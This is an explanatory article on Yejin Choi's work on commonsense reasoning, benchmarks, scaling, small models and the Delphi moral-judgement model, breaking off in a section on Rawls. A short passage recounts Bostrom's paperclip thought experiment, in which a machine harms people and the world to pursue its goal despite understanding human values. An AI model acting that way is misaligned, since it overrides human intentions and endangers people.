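# Yejin Choi on commonsense reasoning, machine morality and the limits of AI

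## Choi's career and her attempts to teach machines common sense

Yejin Choi is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. She took her first degree at Seoul National University and her doctorate at Cornell. She made her name as a professor at the University of Washington and a research manager at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, where she led a project on common sense called Mosaic. In 2022 she won a MacArthur fellowship, an unrestricted grant of $800,000, for work on systems that "understand language and make inferences about the world" (MacArthur Foundation, *Yejin Choi*, 2022). She then became a senior director at the chipmaker NVIDIA. In January 2025 Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for human-centred AI, announced her appointment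 as professor and senior fellow, a post she still holds. She is also co-chief executive of the startup Noeri with her Stanford colleague Carlos Guestrin. Dina (2026) reported the company's launch on 16 November 2026 in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*. Noeri's home page, *The plural of intelligence*, lists her NVIDIA job as a past role.

Most of her research concerns language models. A language model is a neural network that engineers train on text to predict what comes next. The network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given "she put the kettle", the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow, and training adjusts the parameters until the words that actually followed get high probabilities. Researchers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen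 dataset so that it does one job well. Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, training data and computing power. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, often with a human score for reference.

Commonsense knowledge is what people know about everyday objects, events and other people without being told. People rarely write it down, which makes it hard for a system to learn from text. Someone writing about making coffee for a friend may mention that the machine exploded, but probably won't mention that the coffee went into a filter. Researchers call this reporting bias. Choi took up the problem after decades of failed attempts, when much of the field looked down on it. In Stanford HAI's interview *Yejin Choi* (2025), she said that past failure did not settle whether the problem could be solved, since researchers now had far more data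 and computing power.

### Why language and not logic

The fullest account of Choi's reasoning is her essay *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (Choi, 2022), which starts with a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard of two monsters in a tunnel. A computer vision system can name the monsters and the tunnel, but people see a chase. They infer that the pursuer is hostile and the victim is frightened, even though Shepard gave both monsters the same face.

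Choi concludes from this that intuitive inferences are guesses that further information can overturn (the monsters might be practising a dance). She also argues that people make these inferences without going through the alternatives, such as the monsters swimming, and that there is no fixed list of possible conclusions to choose from, because concepts can be combined without limit.

Formal logic was for decades the standard tool for this kind of work, but it suits the job badly for two reasons. It derives what must be true if the premises are true, and almost no interesting conclusion about the monsters is certain in that way. The larger difficulty for Choi is scale, because a logical system needs somebody to supply its variables and rules in advance. "There is no such oracle," she writes, and the sets that scientists wrote by hand turned out too narrow and too brittle. Attaching probabilities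 to the rules makes the conclusions less rigid, but somebody still has to write the rules. Natural language can already describe nearly any situation, and people learn much of what they know through it. Researchers can also feed knowledge written as sentences straight into a language model.

Choi's argument from scale is strong, but her side argument about types of inference is weaker. She holds that only abduction, which is reasoning to the best explanation of what one has observed, yields new information, and that deduction and induction merely rearrange their premises. That is a fair description of deduction, but induction, as usually defined, goes beyond its premises. A rule about all swans, for example, also covers swans that no one has observed. This objection matters little to her overall case, because a logical system with induction added would still need a source for its vocabulary.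 A more serious drawback of her choice to use English is that its sentences have no exact meaning that a program could check for contradictions, and Choi herself lists consistency among the unsolved problems.

### ATOMIC and COMET

Choi worked with Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) to build *ATOMIC*, a collection of if-then statements about everyday events. They asked people to write the statements rather than mining existing text, because reporting bias can leave common sense out of it.

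The team first gathered about 24,000 common event phrases from stories, books, lists of frequent word sequences and a dictionary of idioms. They replaced the people in each phrase with placeholders, so that one entry might be "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", and put a blank where a detail was too rare to be worth keeping. Then they defined nine relations, each of which amounts to a question about the event. Seven of them apply to the compliment as follows, where "x" marks the person who acts and "o" marks others:

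| Relation | Question | Entry in ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why did X do it? | X wanted to be nice |
| xReact | How does X feel? | X will feel good |
| oReact | How does Y feel? | Y will feel flattered |
| xWant | What will X want to do next? | X will want to chat with Y |
| oWant | What will Y want to do next? | Y will compliment X back |
| oEffect | What happens to Y? | Y will smile |
| xAttr | What is X like? | X is caring |

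The other two, xNeed and xEffect, cover what X has to do beforehand and what happens to X as a result. For "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", the xNeed entry is that X needs to put the coffee in the filter, and the xEffect entry is that X gets thanked.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, supplied the answers. For each relation, up to three workers wrote as many as four answers in their own words. Where a relation might not apply, as with events that affect nobody else, the form first asked whether it did. This produced 877,000 statements, and a later version held 1.3 million by the time of Choi's essay. Sap and colleagues showed a sample to other workers, who judged 86.2% of the entries valid. ATOMIC is thus a record of what crowdworkers expect. Their expectations about coffee filters can be treated as fact, but those about people are sometimes closer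 to opinion. For example, the entries under "PersonX calls the police" describe X as "lawful" and "responsible".

Even a million statements cover very little of daily life. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, therefore used ATOMIC as training material for a model that could write new entries. They took GPT, OpenAI's first language model of that name, and fine-tuned it on 710,000 ATOMIC statements. Each has a subject *s* ("PersonX goes to the mall"), a relation *r* (xIntent) and an object *o* ("to buy clothes"). The model receives *s* and *r* and has to produce *o*. Training maximises the probability of the right object, word by word:

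log P(*o* | *s*, *r*) = Σₜ log P(*o*ₜ | *s*, *r*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁)

Here *o*ₜ is the *t*-th word of the object. In the example, the model should assign "to" a high probability after seeing the event and the relation, then "buy" after "to", and then "clothes". The sum includes only the words of the object, so how well the model predicts the event doesn't affect it.

Bosselut and colleagues tested COMET on events that were not in its training data, with five workers judging each answer. When the model gave only its best answer for each event, the workers accepted 77.5% of its answers, compared with 86% of the entries written by people. When it gave ten, the figure fell to about 56%, partly because at most one of ten different answers can be right when the correct entry is "none". In one mistake, COMET gave "to be mean" as the intention behind "X spoils somebody rotten".

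In October 2019, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicly posted failures of GPT-2, OpenAI's next model, on a prompt about stacking kindling and dropping matches. Choi was about to give a talk on her own system, COMET, and tried a slightly reworded version of the prompt on it (Quanta Magazine, 2020). COMET answered that Gary wanted "to start a fire" and first needed "to get a lighter". Choi's essay counts both answers as correct, although someone who already has matches doesn't need a lighter. ATOMIC has no entry for stacking kindling, so the model was certainly generalising.

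Some of COMET's common sense came from ordinary text rather than from the handwritten knowledge. Bosselut and colleagues also trained a copy of COMET from scratch, without GPT's earlier training on books, and it scored 49.5% on the ten-answer test, seven points lower than the original. They repeated the experiment with ConceptNet, an older collection of general facts, where the only training statement about mangoes concerned salsa. COMET still classed a mango as a fruit, while the copy trained from scratch classed it as a spice. Choi writes in her essay that two years later her colleagues had GPT-3, a much larger model, generate a new ATOMIC, which beat the human-written one in scale, quality and diversity. Because of reporting bias, text had looked like a poorer source of common sense than it proved to be once models were large enough. Choi's group nevertheless used the recipe of a "textbook"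 plus a language model again for Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgements.

### Tests that surface clues should not solve

Choi's group also wrote benchmarks, and the main problem was preventing programs from using shortcuts to answer the questions. One benchmark was modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles written by experts. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% right on versions of the test, but some of the puzzles were flawed. For example, when a puzzle says that lions eat zebras because "they" are predators, a program can choose "lions" just because that word often occurs near "predators".

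Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues created a far larger set of these puzzles for *WinoGrande* (2019). Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 sentences in near-identical pairs, each built around a word from a random how-to article to vary the topics. Three other workers checked every question, and 53,000 passed. The team then applied an automatic filter called AfLite. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on 6,000 of the questions and used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of these lists, and had them guess the answers to the rest. Classifiers this simple cannot do commonsense reasoning, so if at least three quarters of the guesses on a question were right, its numbers probably contained a clue to the answer. The filter removed the 500 such questions with the highest share of correct guesses and repeated the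 process until a round found fewer than 500 to remove.

The filter caught patterns that a human editor would easily miss. In one discarded question, a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. The answer is "balls", which can be guessed by matching "exciting" with "loves", without knowing anything about monkeys. In a question that the filter kept, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, and the task is to work out which of them had less time to get ready for school. After filtering, 12,282 questions remained.

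HellaSwag's predecessor, SWAG, gave a video caption and four possible continuations, three of them machine-written. Within months, the language model BERT came close to human scores. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that hiding the caption lowered BERT's accuracy only from 86.7% to 74.8%, because it had learned to recognise machine-written text. For the new test, they had GPT write the wrong endings, replaced those that BERT spotted easily, and repeated this until BERT struggled. People then removed the wrong endings that sounded realistic. The remaining ones look plausible in style but are absurd in content, such as the advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

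Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (*SocialIQA*, 2019) built Social IQa, a test about motives and feelings, by turning ATOMIC events into short scenes with three possible answers each. In one scene, Alex spills food all over the floor, and the question is what Alex will want to do next. The correct answer is "mop up". Some of the wrong answers are right answers to a different question about the same scene, such as what happened just before, so they read as naturally as the correct one.

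| Benchmark (2019) | Guessing | Best model at release | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 50% | 79.1% | 94.0% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 47.3% | 95.6% |
| Social IQa | 33% | 64.5% | 84.4% |

Even these scores somewhat overstate the models' ability. BERT got 45.5% of the Social IQa development items right without seeing the scene or the question. RoBERTa reached 79.1% on WinoGrande only after training on a set that included the questions AfLite had removed. When trained only on the questions AfLite kept, it did no better than guessing.

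### What the later scores mean

The gap between machines and people then shrank quickly. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that a system called UNICORN scored 91.2% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 after seeing only a few examples. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model, scores about 92% on HellaSwag. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

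The models may have seen the answers in training. This is a serious worry for the original Winograd puzzles, 58% of which appear in one large training corpus, but much less so for WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that about 1% of WinoGrande's public validation questions appear online, and reports tests in which memorisation made little difference. Models did do worse on reworded questions, with the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 falling from 78% to 70%, but some of that drop may well come from a change in scoring. The rewording moved the blank to the end of the sentence, so the team could no longer add up the probabilities of the words after it. They added up the probabilities of the words in the answer instead, which puts a two-word answer at a disadvantage against a one-word answer.

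The complaint about surface clues is better supported, at least for HellaSwag. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the question or replaced it with filler text, and about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. Qwen still scored 70% when given only the four endings. SWAG failed because of the same weakness, which is nearly as large in HellaSwag. A 2018 model wrote the wrong endings, including one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. BERT could not reliably detect such writing in 2019, but its successors can. A filter removes the clues that the filtering model can find, so it becomes less effective as models improve. Zellers and colleagues expected this and wrote that benchmarks would have to evolve along with the models.

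The 92% score is still meaningful, because reading the question raises Qwen's score by 22 points, and recognizing that the vinyl sentence is nonsense takes some knowledge of the world. It seems fair to conclude that by the mid-2020s language models could usually pick out the sensible continuation of a short everyday scene, but that HellaSwag overstates how much they rely on reasoning from the scene to do so.

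All three benchmarks are also limited by being multiple choice, a format Choi criticises in her essay for missing how intuition works. A person looking at Shepard's monsters comes up with the chase unaided. A perfect score would not show whether a model produces the sensible answer when it isn't given a list of options, or whether it does so every time. COMET's ratings were an early attempt to measure how well a model produces its own answers. Choi's 2023 TED talk was about whether models are reliable, and by then anyone could ask a large language model questions and see it get an easy one wrong.

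## Her case that large models are capable and unreliable at once

In her 2023 TED talk, *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, Choi described GPT-4's poor answers to three everyday questions, although AI had passed the bar exam, a far harder test for people. Asked how long thirty pieces of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five took five hours, GPT-4 answered 30 hours, as though the clothes had to dry one after another. Asked to measure six litres with a twelve-litre jug and a six-litre jug, it proposed several rounds of pouring that ended with six litres in a jug it had just emptied. It also answered that cycling over a bridge above nails, screws and broken glass was highly likely to cause a flat tyre.

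Three hand-picked questions can't show how often a model fails. Choi had made much the same point the previous December in a *New York Times Magazine* interview, *An A.I. Pioneer on What We Should Really Fear* (Marchese, 2022). She objected to people judging GPT-3 by its best output, because a human had picked that output. Judging a model by its worst output has the same flaw. Still, the examples show that a model can pass a hard exam and fail at something easy, which would be very odd in a person.

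Choi argues that this is because text leaves out most of what people need to understand it. She compares common sense to dark matter, which physicists cannot see but infer from its effect on visible matter. Text is the visible part, and the unspoken rules about how objects and people behave are the rest. For example, programmers can write down that birds fly and penguins don't, but people also know, without being given a list, that newborn birds, caged birds and birds covered in oil don't fly. But the comparison understates how much common sense text contains. GPT-3 had already generated a better version of ATOMIC than crowdworkers had, and Choi conceded in the talk that the largest models keep acquiring more commonsense knowledge.

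Part of her objection to scaling is political: only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, outside researchers cannot properly inspect them, and the carbon footprint is massive. The rest is about how the models learn. She called silly mistakes "an unavoidable side effect" of teaching AI through brute-force scale. A company could fix each mistake by adding similar examples to the training data, but people get such questions right without practising on similar ones, and children don't need to read a trillion words first. In her view, a model trained to predict the next word picks up knowledge only as a by-product, whereas people form hypotheses about the world and test them.

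She was more cautious when TED's head, Chris Anderson, pressed her after the talk. She agreed that scale improved performance across the board, but said nobody yet knew whether it would be enough. Even if it were, she would dislike a world in which only a few companies could create and own such models. This position is much easier to defend than "unavoidable", and a large model with perfect common sense would still not answer her objection to concentrated ownership.

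### What she fears and does not fear

Choi also doubts that AI can be safe without common sense. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills people to use them as raw material. Choi says that adding the rule "do not kill humans" would not solve the problem, because the machine might then kill all the trees. She argues that there are endless other things it shouldn't do, such as stealing and lying. She objects to hand-written logic for the same reason.

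Choi says the machine kills people because it lacks a basic understanding of human values. Bostrom's worry also covers a machine that understands those values but makes paperclips anyway because that is its goal. Common sense would help a machine that is trying to do what its owner meant, but it wouldn't give a machine that goal.

When Marchese asked whether the paperclip case worried her, Choi said no, but added that it would be a concern if people deployed "stupid A.I." to optimise for one thing, which she considered more a human error than an AI error. She doubted that AI would ever be sentient, and compared believing that it already was to believing in tarot cards. She also saw no reason to think that artificial general intelligence was close. She wanted to prevent more ordinary harms, such as a system suggesting something dangerous to a child, making racist statements or agreeing that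 the Holocaust never happened.

### Accuracy on problems with many steps

In *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), Choi's group also ran controlled tests of how accuracy changes as a problem needs more steps. They drew each problem as a graph of intermediate results. In the multiplication task, for example, the steps for 7 × 49 are 7 × 9 = 63 (write 3, carry 6), then 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. Larger numbers make the graph deeper and wider. The other tasks were logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest total without using two adjacent ones.

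ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and GPT-4 got 59%. On all the tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The pattern was the same when they trained it on solutions with every step written out, and when they trained it for far longer, which cost $50,000 without the steps and $40,000 with them.

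Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of multiplying. Some parts of an answer are easy to guess, which they measured as relative information gain:

RelativeIG(*Y*, *X*) = (H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)) / H(*Y*)

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about one digit of the answer, and H(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty left once some digits of the question are known. The last digits of the two numbers completely determine the last digit of the product, so the gain is 1. The two first digits nearly determine the first digit of the product, with a gain of 0.79. The same pairs give a gain of only about 0.1 for the neighbouring digits of the product. The models got the first and last digits right much more often than the whole answer. They also did better on problems whose intermediate calculations had appeared often in training. When a model wrote out its working for four-digit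 by two-digit problems, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

The paper's theoretical argument is that errors compound. If each of *n* steps goes wrong independently with probability ε, the chance that they all go right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. An error rate of 1% gives 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. When each step uses the result of the one before, a later step might also repair an earlier mistake. Let *s*ₙ be the chance of being right after *n* steps, and *c* the highest chance that a step turns a wrong result into a right one. Then:

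*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*(1 − *s*ₙ₋₁)

As *n* grows, this ceiling approaches *c*/(*c* + ε). Dziri and colleagues assumed that *c* is far smaller than ε, since a model that continues from a wrong number will normally reach the right one only by luck. On that assumption, the model will almost always fail on long problems. But the ceiling can be much higher for a system that looks for its own mistakes. If ε is 1% and *c* is 50%, it is 98%. The argument therefore depends on whether models can check their work. Dziri and colleagues recognized this possibility and suggested adding planning modules and methods that refine a first answer.

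### Models that write better than they read

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West, Choi and their colleagues asked whether models understand what they produce. People usually have to understand a type of text before they can write it expertly. The team hypothesized that models don't need to, so a model that writes as well as a person will understand less than that person does.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including HellaSwag and Social IQa. Each model wrote its own answer, which crowdworkers judged, and then tried to pick the right answer from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing, and on seven both models did. The gap grew when the wrong options were subtle. In a summarisation task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong summaries were off topic, but only 19% of the time when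 they were close to the right one. They also asked the models about texts the models had written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, and then answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

The results on choosing are stronger than those on self-questioning, because the team assumed, without testing it, that people could answer questions about their own writing. The image experiments are weaker still, because Midjourney made the pictures and different systems interpreted them, so a failure there does not show that a model misunderstood its own output. The paper also cites research in which models found and corrected their own errors, an ability that became much more important over the next three years.

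### The argument in 2026

The TED questions and their answers have been online since 2023, so a current model could answer them correctly from memory. Newer problems are a better test, and results on those that require long chains of reasoning are strong evidence against the pessimistic reading of *Faith and Fate*. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI has since found proofs for open research problems as well. One wrong step can ruin a proof, so a system whose errors compounded as Dziri and colleagues assumed would have had almost no chance of succeeding. Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Coding agents also now often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a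 day or more.

It is hard to say how much of this came from size. OpenAI built its early reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, on the existing model GPT-4o and had them use more computing power on each answer, according to the news site The Decoder. Much of the remaining improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This tends to preserve reasoning that catches mistakes, which raises *c* in the formula. These methods don't require a larger network, but they do require a great deal of computing power, so whether they count as scaling depends partly on the definition.

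Choi deserves some credit for stressing the importance of reasoning algorithms that run while a model is answering, as she did in *Common Sense*, the abstract of a 2023 keynote. She expected them to help smaller academic models compete with industry's, but the largest companies adopted the idea too. Her stronger claim, that models built by scaling will unavoidably make silly mistakes, looks doubtful for mathematics but is harder to dismiss for everyday questions.

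One such question, which spread online in early 2026, asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a Mastodon post whose author had tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four said walk, which would leave the car at home. For its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, the software company Opper also put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them said drive. Only five of the 53 models did at least that well, and GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Still, more than a quarter of the people got it wrong, which is awkward for Choi's description of such problems as ones that even children can do.

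*The Model Says Walk* (2026) suggests that models make this mistake because they weigh distance even when the errand requires the car. The study varied the distance and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is a sensible answer. In each of the seven models, the preference for walking fell as distance grew, and the curve had the same shape for both errands. Needing the car should have made distance irrelevant, but it only shifted the car-wash curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. At 100 metres, six of the models preferred walking in every wording of the question, while GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving.

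The models often have the knowledge they need. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when its instructions contained only a framework for structured reasoning. When the same framework was placed inside longer instructions, like those companies use in products, the model was right in none of 20 attempts with one version and six of 20 with another. This supports Choi's complaint about robustness more than her claim that models lack a grasp of how the world works. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, although *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) still shows Gemini and DeepSeek recommending a walk.

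AI agents are uneven at professional work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. This unevenness differs from the kind in the TED talk because such code is hard for people too. Choi's thesis depends on failures at things people find easy, so the car wash example is better evidence for it.

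### Small models and better data

Choi proposes building smaller models instead and training them on better data. In Morrison's *David, Goliath, and the future of AI*, her example of good learning is a driver who learned in San Francisco and can immediately drive in Oklahoma, without needing millions of examples from there. For a model, this means doing well on problems unlike those in its training data. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, a study Choi co-wrote at NVIDIA, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for the kind of training data that produces this ability.

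Their method uses gradients. When a model trains on an example, its parameters shift slightly in the direction that makes the right answer more probable, and the gradient is the list of numbers that gives this direction. If ℓ is the model's error, the benefit to an example *z*′ from training on *z* is roughly proportional to:

∇ℓ(*z*) · ∇ℓ(*z*′)

The product is large when the two gradients point the same way, which means that the examples teach similar things. A dataset whose gradients point in many directions should therefore teach more. Jung and colleagues computed the gradients with a small model of 0.5 billion parameters, scaled them to equal length and compressed each to 1,024 numbers. They then calculated a diversity score, G-Vendi:

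G-Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between all the gradients, and each gives the share of the variation that lies along one independent direction. The score is 1 if every example points the same way, and 50 if the examples spread evenly over 50 independent directions.

To test the score, the team generated 1.5 million mathematics problems, drew subsets that varied in size and diversity, and trained a model on each. Among subsets of 100,000 problems, the G-Vendi ranking closely matched the ranking by performance on unfamiliar benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.75 for a measure based on similarity of meaning. Models trained on some diverse sets of 10,000 problems outperformed models trained on less diverse sets of 100,000. But quantity mattered more on tests that resembled the training data.

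Another experiment helps explain the difference. One dataset drew on 10,000 example problems and 100 invented personas, so its reasoning varied more than its topics. The other drew on 100 examples and 10,000 personas. After training on 10,000 problems from the first dataset, the model reached 55% of a reference model's performance. With the same number from the second, it reached 38%, even though that dataset had scored higher on the meaning-based measure of diversity.

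Prismatic Synthesis uses the gradients to find gaps in a dataset and fill them. For mathematics, the team started from 94,000 problems and repeated these steps:

1. Sort the existing problems into clusters by gradient, with one cluster for every hundred problems.
2. Show a 72-billion-parameter model five existing problems and have it write a new one.
3. Have a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solve the new problem three times, and discard it unless at least two answers agree.
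4. Keep the problem only if its gradient falls in the smaller half of the clusters, where examples are scarce.

After removing anything that resembled a test question, they had a million problems with solutions, and no person had checked the answers. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on these and called the result PrismMath-7B. The table compares it with its starting model and with two models of the same size that learned from DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1. AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students, and GSM8K consists of simple word problems.

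| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GSM8K Platinum | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (starting model) | 14.2% | 9.9% | 83.8% | 96.1% | 54.1% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 50.0% | 35.0% | 91.4% | 94.0% | 72.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.7% | 33.3% | 92.6% | 89.9% | 72.8% |
| PrismMath-7B | 57.1% | 38.3% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 75.3% |

PrismMath beat R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on six of the seven tests and had the best score of all the models compared on four, though its average lead was a modest 2.5 points. The rise on AIME 2024 was much larger, from 14% to 57%, with no increase in model size, so better training can clearly produce some of the gains people had credited to scale. The method also worked on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy there was 74% with the new data, up from 66% with the best earlier mixture, which had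 about twice as many examples. Ordinary synthetic data stopped helping at 50,000 to 100,000 examples.

Jung and colleagues stress that their teacher was 20 times smaller than R1. But that 32-billion-parameter teacher, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had been trained on R1's output, so PrismMath's reasoning came indirectly from a very large model. Choi also helped create OpenThoughts, an open dataset meant to let researchers outside the big companies train small reasoning models. It too relied on R1, whose solutions were in a version used to train OpenThinker2. Her work on RLP ("reinforcement as a pretraining objective") is closer to her TED talk's complaint about next-word prediction. According to TWIML AI's *The Evolution of Reasoning in Small Language Models with Yejin Choi* (2026), the method rewards a model for thinking before it predicts the next word, during the first stage of training instead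 of afterwards.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen steeply since Choi's TED talk, so a university can soon afford abilities that only a few companies had until recently. The newest abilities still appear first in those companies' models. Models that anyone can download follow some months later, but they can still be large and expensive to train. Small models have become far more useful than the scaling argument of 2023 suggested, but the best of them still learn from large ones, so Choi's worry about who gets to build large models still applies.

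## Delphi, a model trained to predict moral judgements

Two years before her TED talk, Choi's group tried to give a machine some of the knowledge she thinks the paperclip machine lacks. The group collected examples of what people approve and disapprove of, instead of writing rules, and trained a language model called Delphi to predict the verdict on new cases. Liwei Jiang of the University of Washington led the work. A user types in a situation, and Delphi returns a short verdict such as "it's rude". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) present these verdicts as descriptive judgements, which state what people think is right or wrong, not what is right or wrong.

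### The Norm Bank

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million examples that the team assembled from five existing datasets. Most come from the Social Chemistry dataset, whose creators took 104,000 everyday situations from the advice column Dear Abby, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. Crowdworkers then wrote rules of thumb about the situations. Each rule joins a judgement ("it's rude") to an action ("running the blender at 5am").

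| Source | What people judged | Examples in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Everyday actions | 1,449,000 |
| Moral Stories | What characters do in very short stories | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Which of two actions is worse | 28,000 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Whether online posts are offensive or lewd | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Short scenarios chosen to be uncontroversial | 21,000 |

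Most of the examples are reworded versions of others. The team wrote each Social Chemistry action in four ways: alone, as a question, with the situation it came from, and as a question with that situation. For example, "Change plans if there's a good reason" also became "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?" Actions from Moral Stories appear in six versions, because the team could also add the character's intention. For a further 478,000 examples, they paired rules of thumb with reversed copies. The correct response to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" is "no, it is kind". Dividing by the number of versions leaves only about 300,000 separate judgements, and the rest help the model cope with different wording.

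### From situation to verdict

The team fine-tuned Unicorn, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 that Choi's colleagues had already trained on commonsense benchmarks. As with COMET, training raises the probability of the right output, here *p*(*j* | *s*), where *s* is the situation and *j* is the judgement people gave. The earlier commonsense training made little difference, since plain T5 did almost as well after being trained on the Norm Bank.

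Delphi has two main modes. In free-form mode, it takes a description or a question and produces a label (good, bad or discretionary, meaning up to the person) and a few words of text. In yes/no mode, it takes a claim, such as "women cannot be scientists", and produces a label (agree or disagree) and a short reply, in this case "no, women can".

Jiang and colleagues' favourite example is "killing a bear", which Delphi labels "it's wrong". Adding "to save a child" changes the verdict to "it's okay", but using "to please a child" instead changes it back, so the verdict doesn't depend only on the word "child". Delphi also rejects exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child. But it mistakenly changes its verdict on killing the bear if the bear is described as ugly, though not if it is described as cute. Its verdict on practising the drums also changes with small differences in time, from okay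 at 12:00 and 12:15 to rude at 12:30. Jiang and colleagues found that harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions could also mislead Delphi, which labelled "performing genocide" wrong but accepted it "if it creates jobs".

### How accurate the predictions were

To test Delphi, the team sampled 1,000 unseen examples for each mode, asked three Mechanical Turk workers whether each answer was plausible, and took the majority verdict. The workers accepted 91.2% of the free-form answers and 94.3% of the yes/no answers, which gives the headline figure of 92.8%. This figure measures agreement with crowdworkers, who had also supplied the training judgements, and "plausible" is a fairly lenient standard.

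The paper sets this against 60.2% for GPT-3, but the two figures come from different tests. For GPT-3, the team described each possible label in words and took whichever one the model found most probable. No one rated its answers, and it saw no examples first. The comparison is fairer when each measure has its own column, with scores averaged over the two modes:

| Model | Correct labels | Answers accepted by workers |
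|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, shown 30 examples | 75.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-3, shown none | 60.2% | not tested |

The label scores count "good" and "discretionary" as the same answer. When Delphi had to tell them apart in free-form mode, its accuracy was 80.4%. Delphi also beat GPT-3 on 259 situations that the team wrote by hand to test changes of context, scoring 88.7% against 75.4% for GPT-3's better result.

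Chat models narrowed the gap. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report scores of 79.4% for GPT-3.5 and 79.5% for GPT-4, both without examples. They conclude that general training doesn't fully enable a model to predict moral judgements. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and several generations of models have followed it, so these scores are weak evidence about chat models in 2026.

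They also make the Norm Bank's contribution look larger than it was. Delphi had trained on over a million examples in the same format as the test, and GPT-3's label score rose by 15 points after just 30 such examples. In another experiment, the team trained a smaller T5 on 0.1% of the Norm Bank, about 1,400 examples, and it reached 86.9%. The model had probably already learned many common norms from ordinary text, as COMET had learned common sense, and needed the examples partly to learn what kind of answer to give.

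### Rawls's procedure and its limits

The team took its theory from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in 1951. Rawls suggested collecting people's judgements about particular cases and looking for principles that would account for them. This approach is bottom-up because it starts from cases rather than from a principle such as Kant's categorical imperative. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for following it. The first is that abstract rules conflict in real situations (lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks one rule to keep another) and AI systems struggle to apply them. This closely resembles Choi's case against hand-written logic. The second is that learning from many people's judgements reduces the influence of the researchers' own values.

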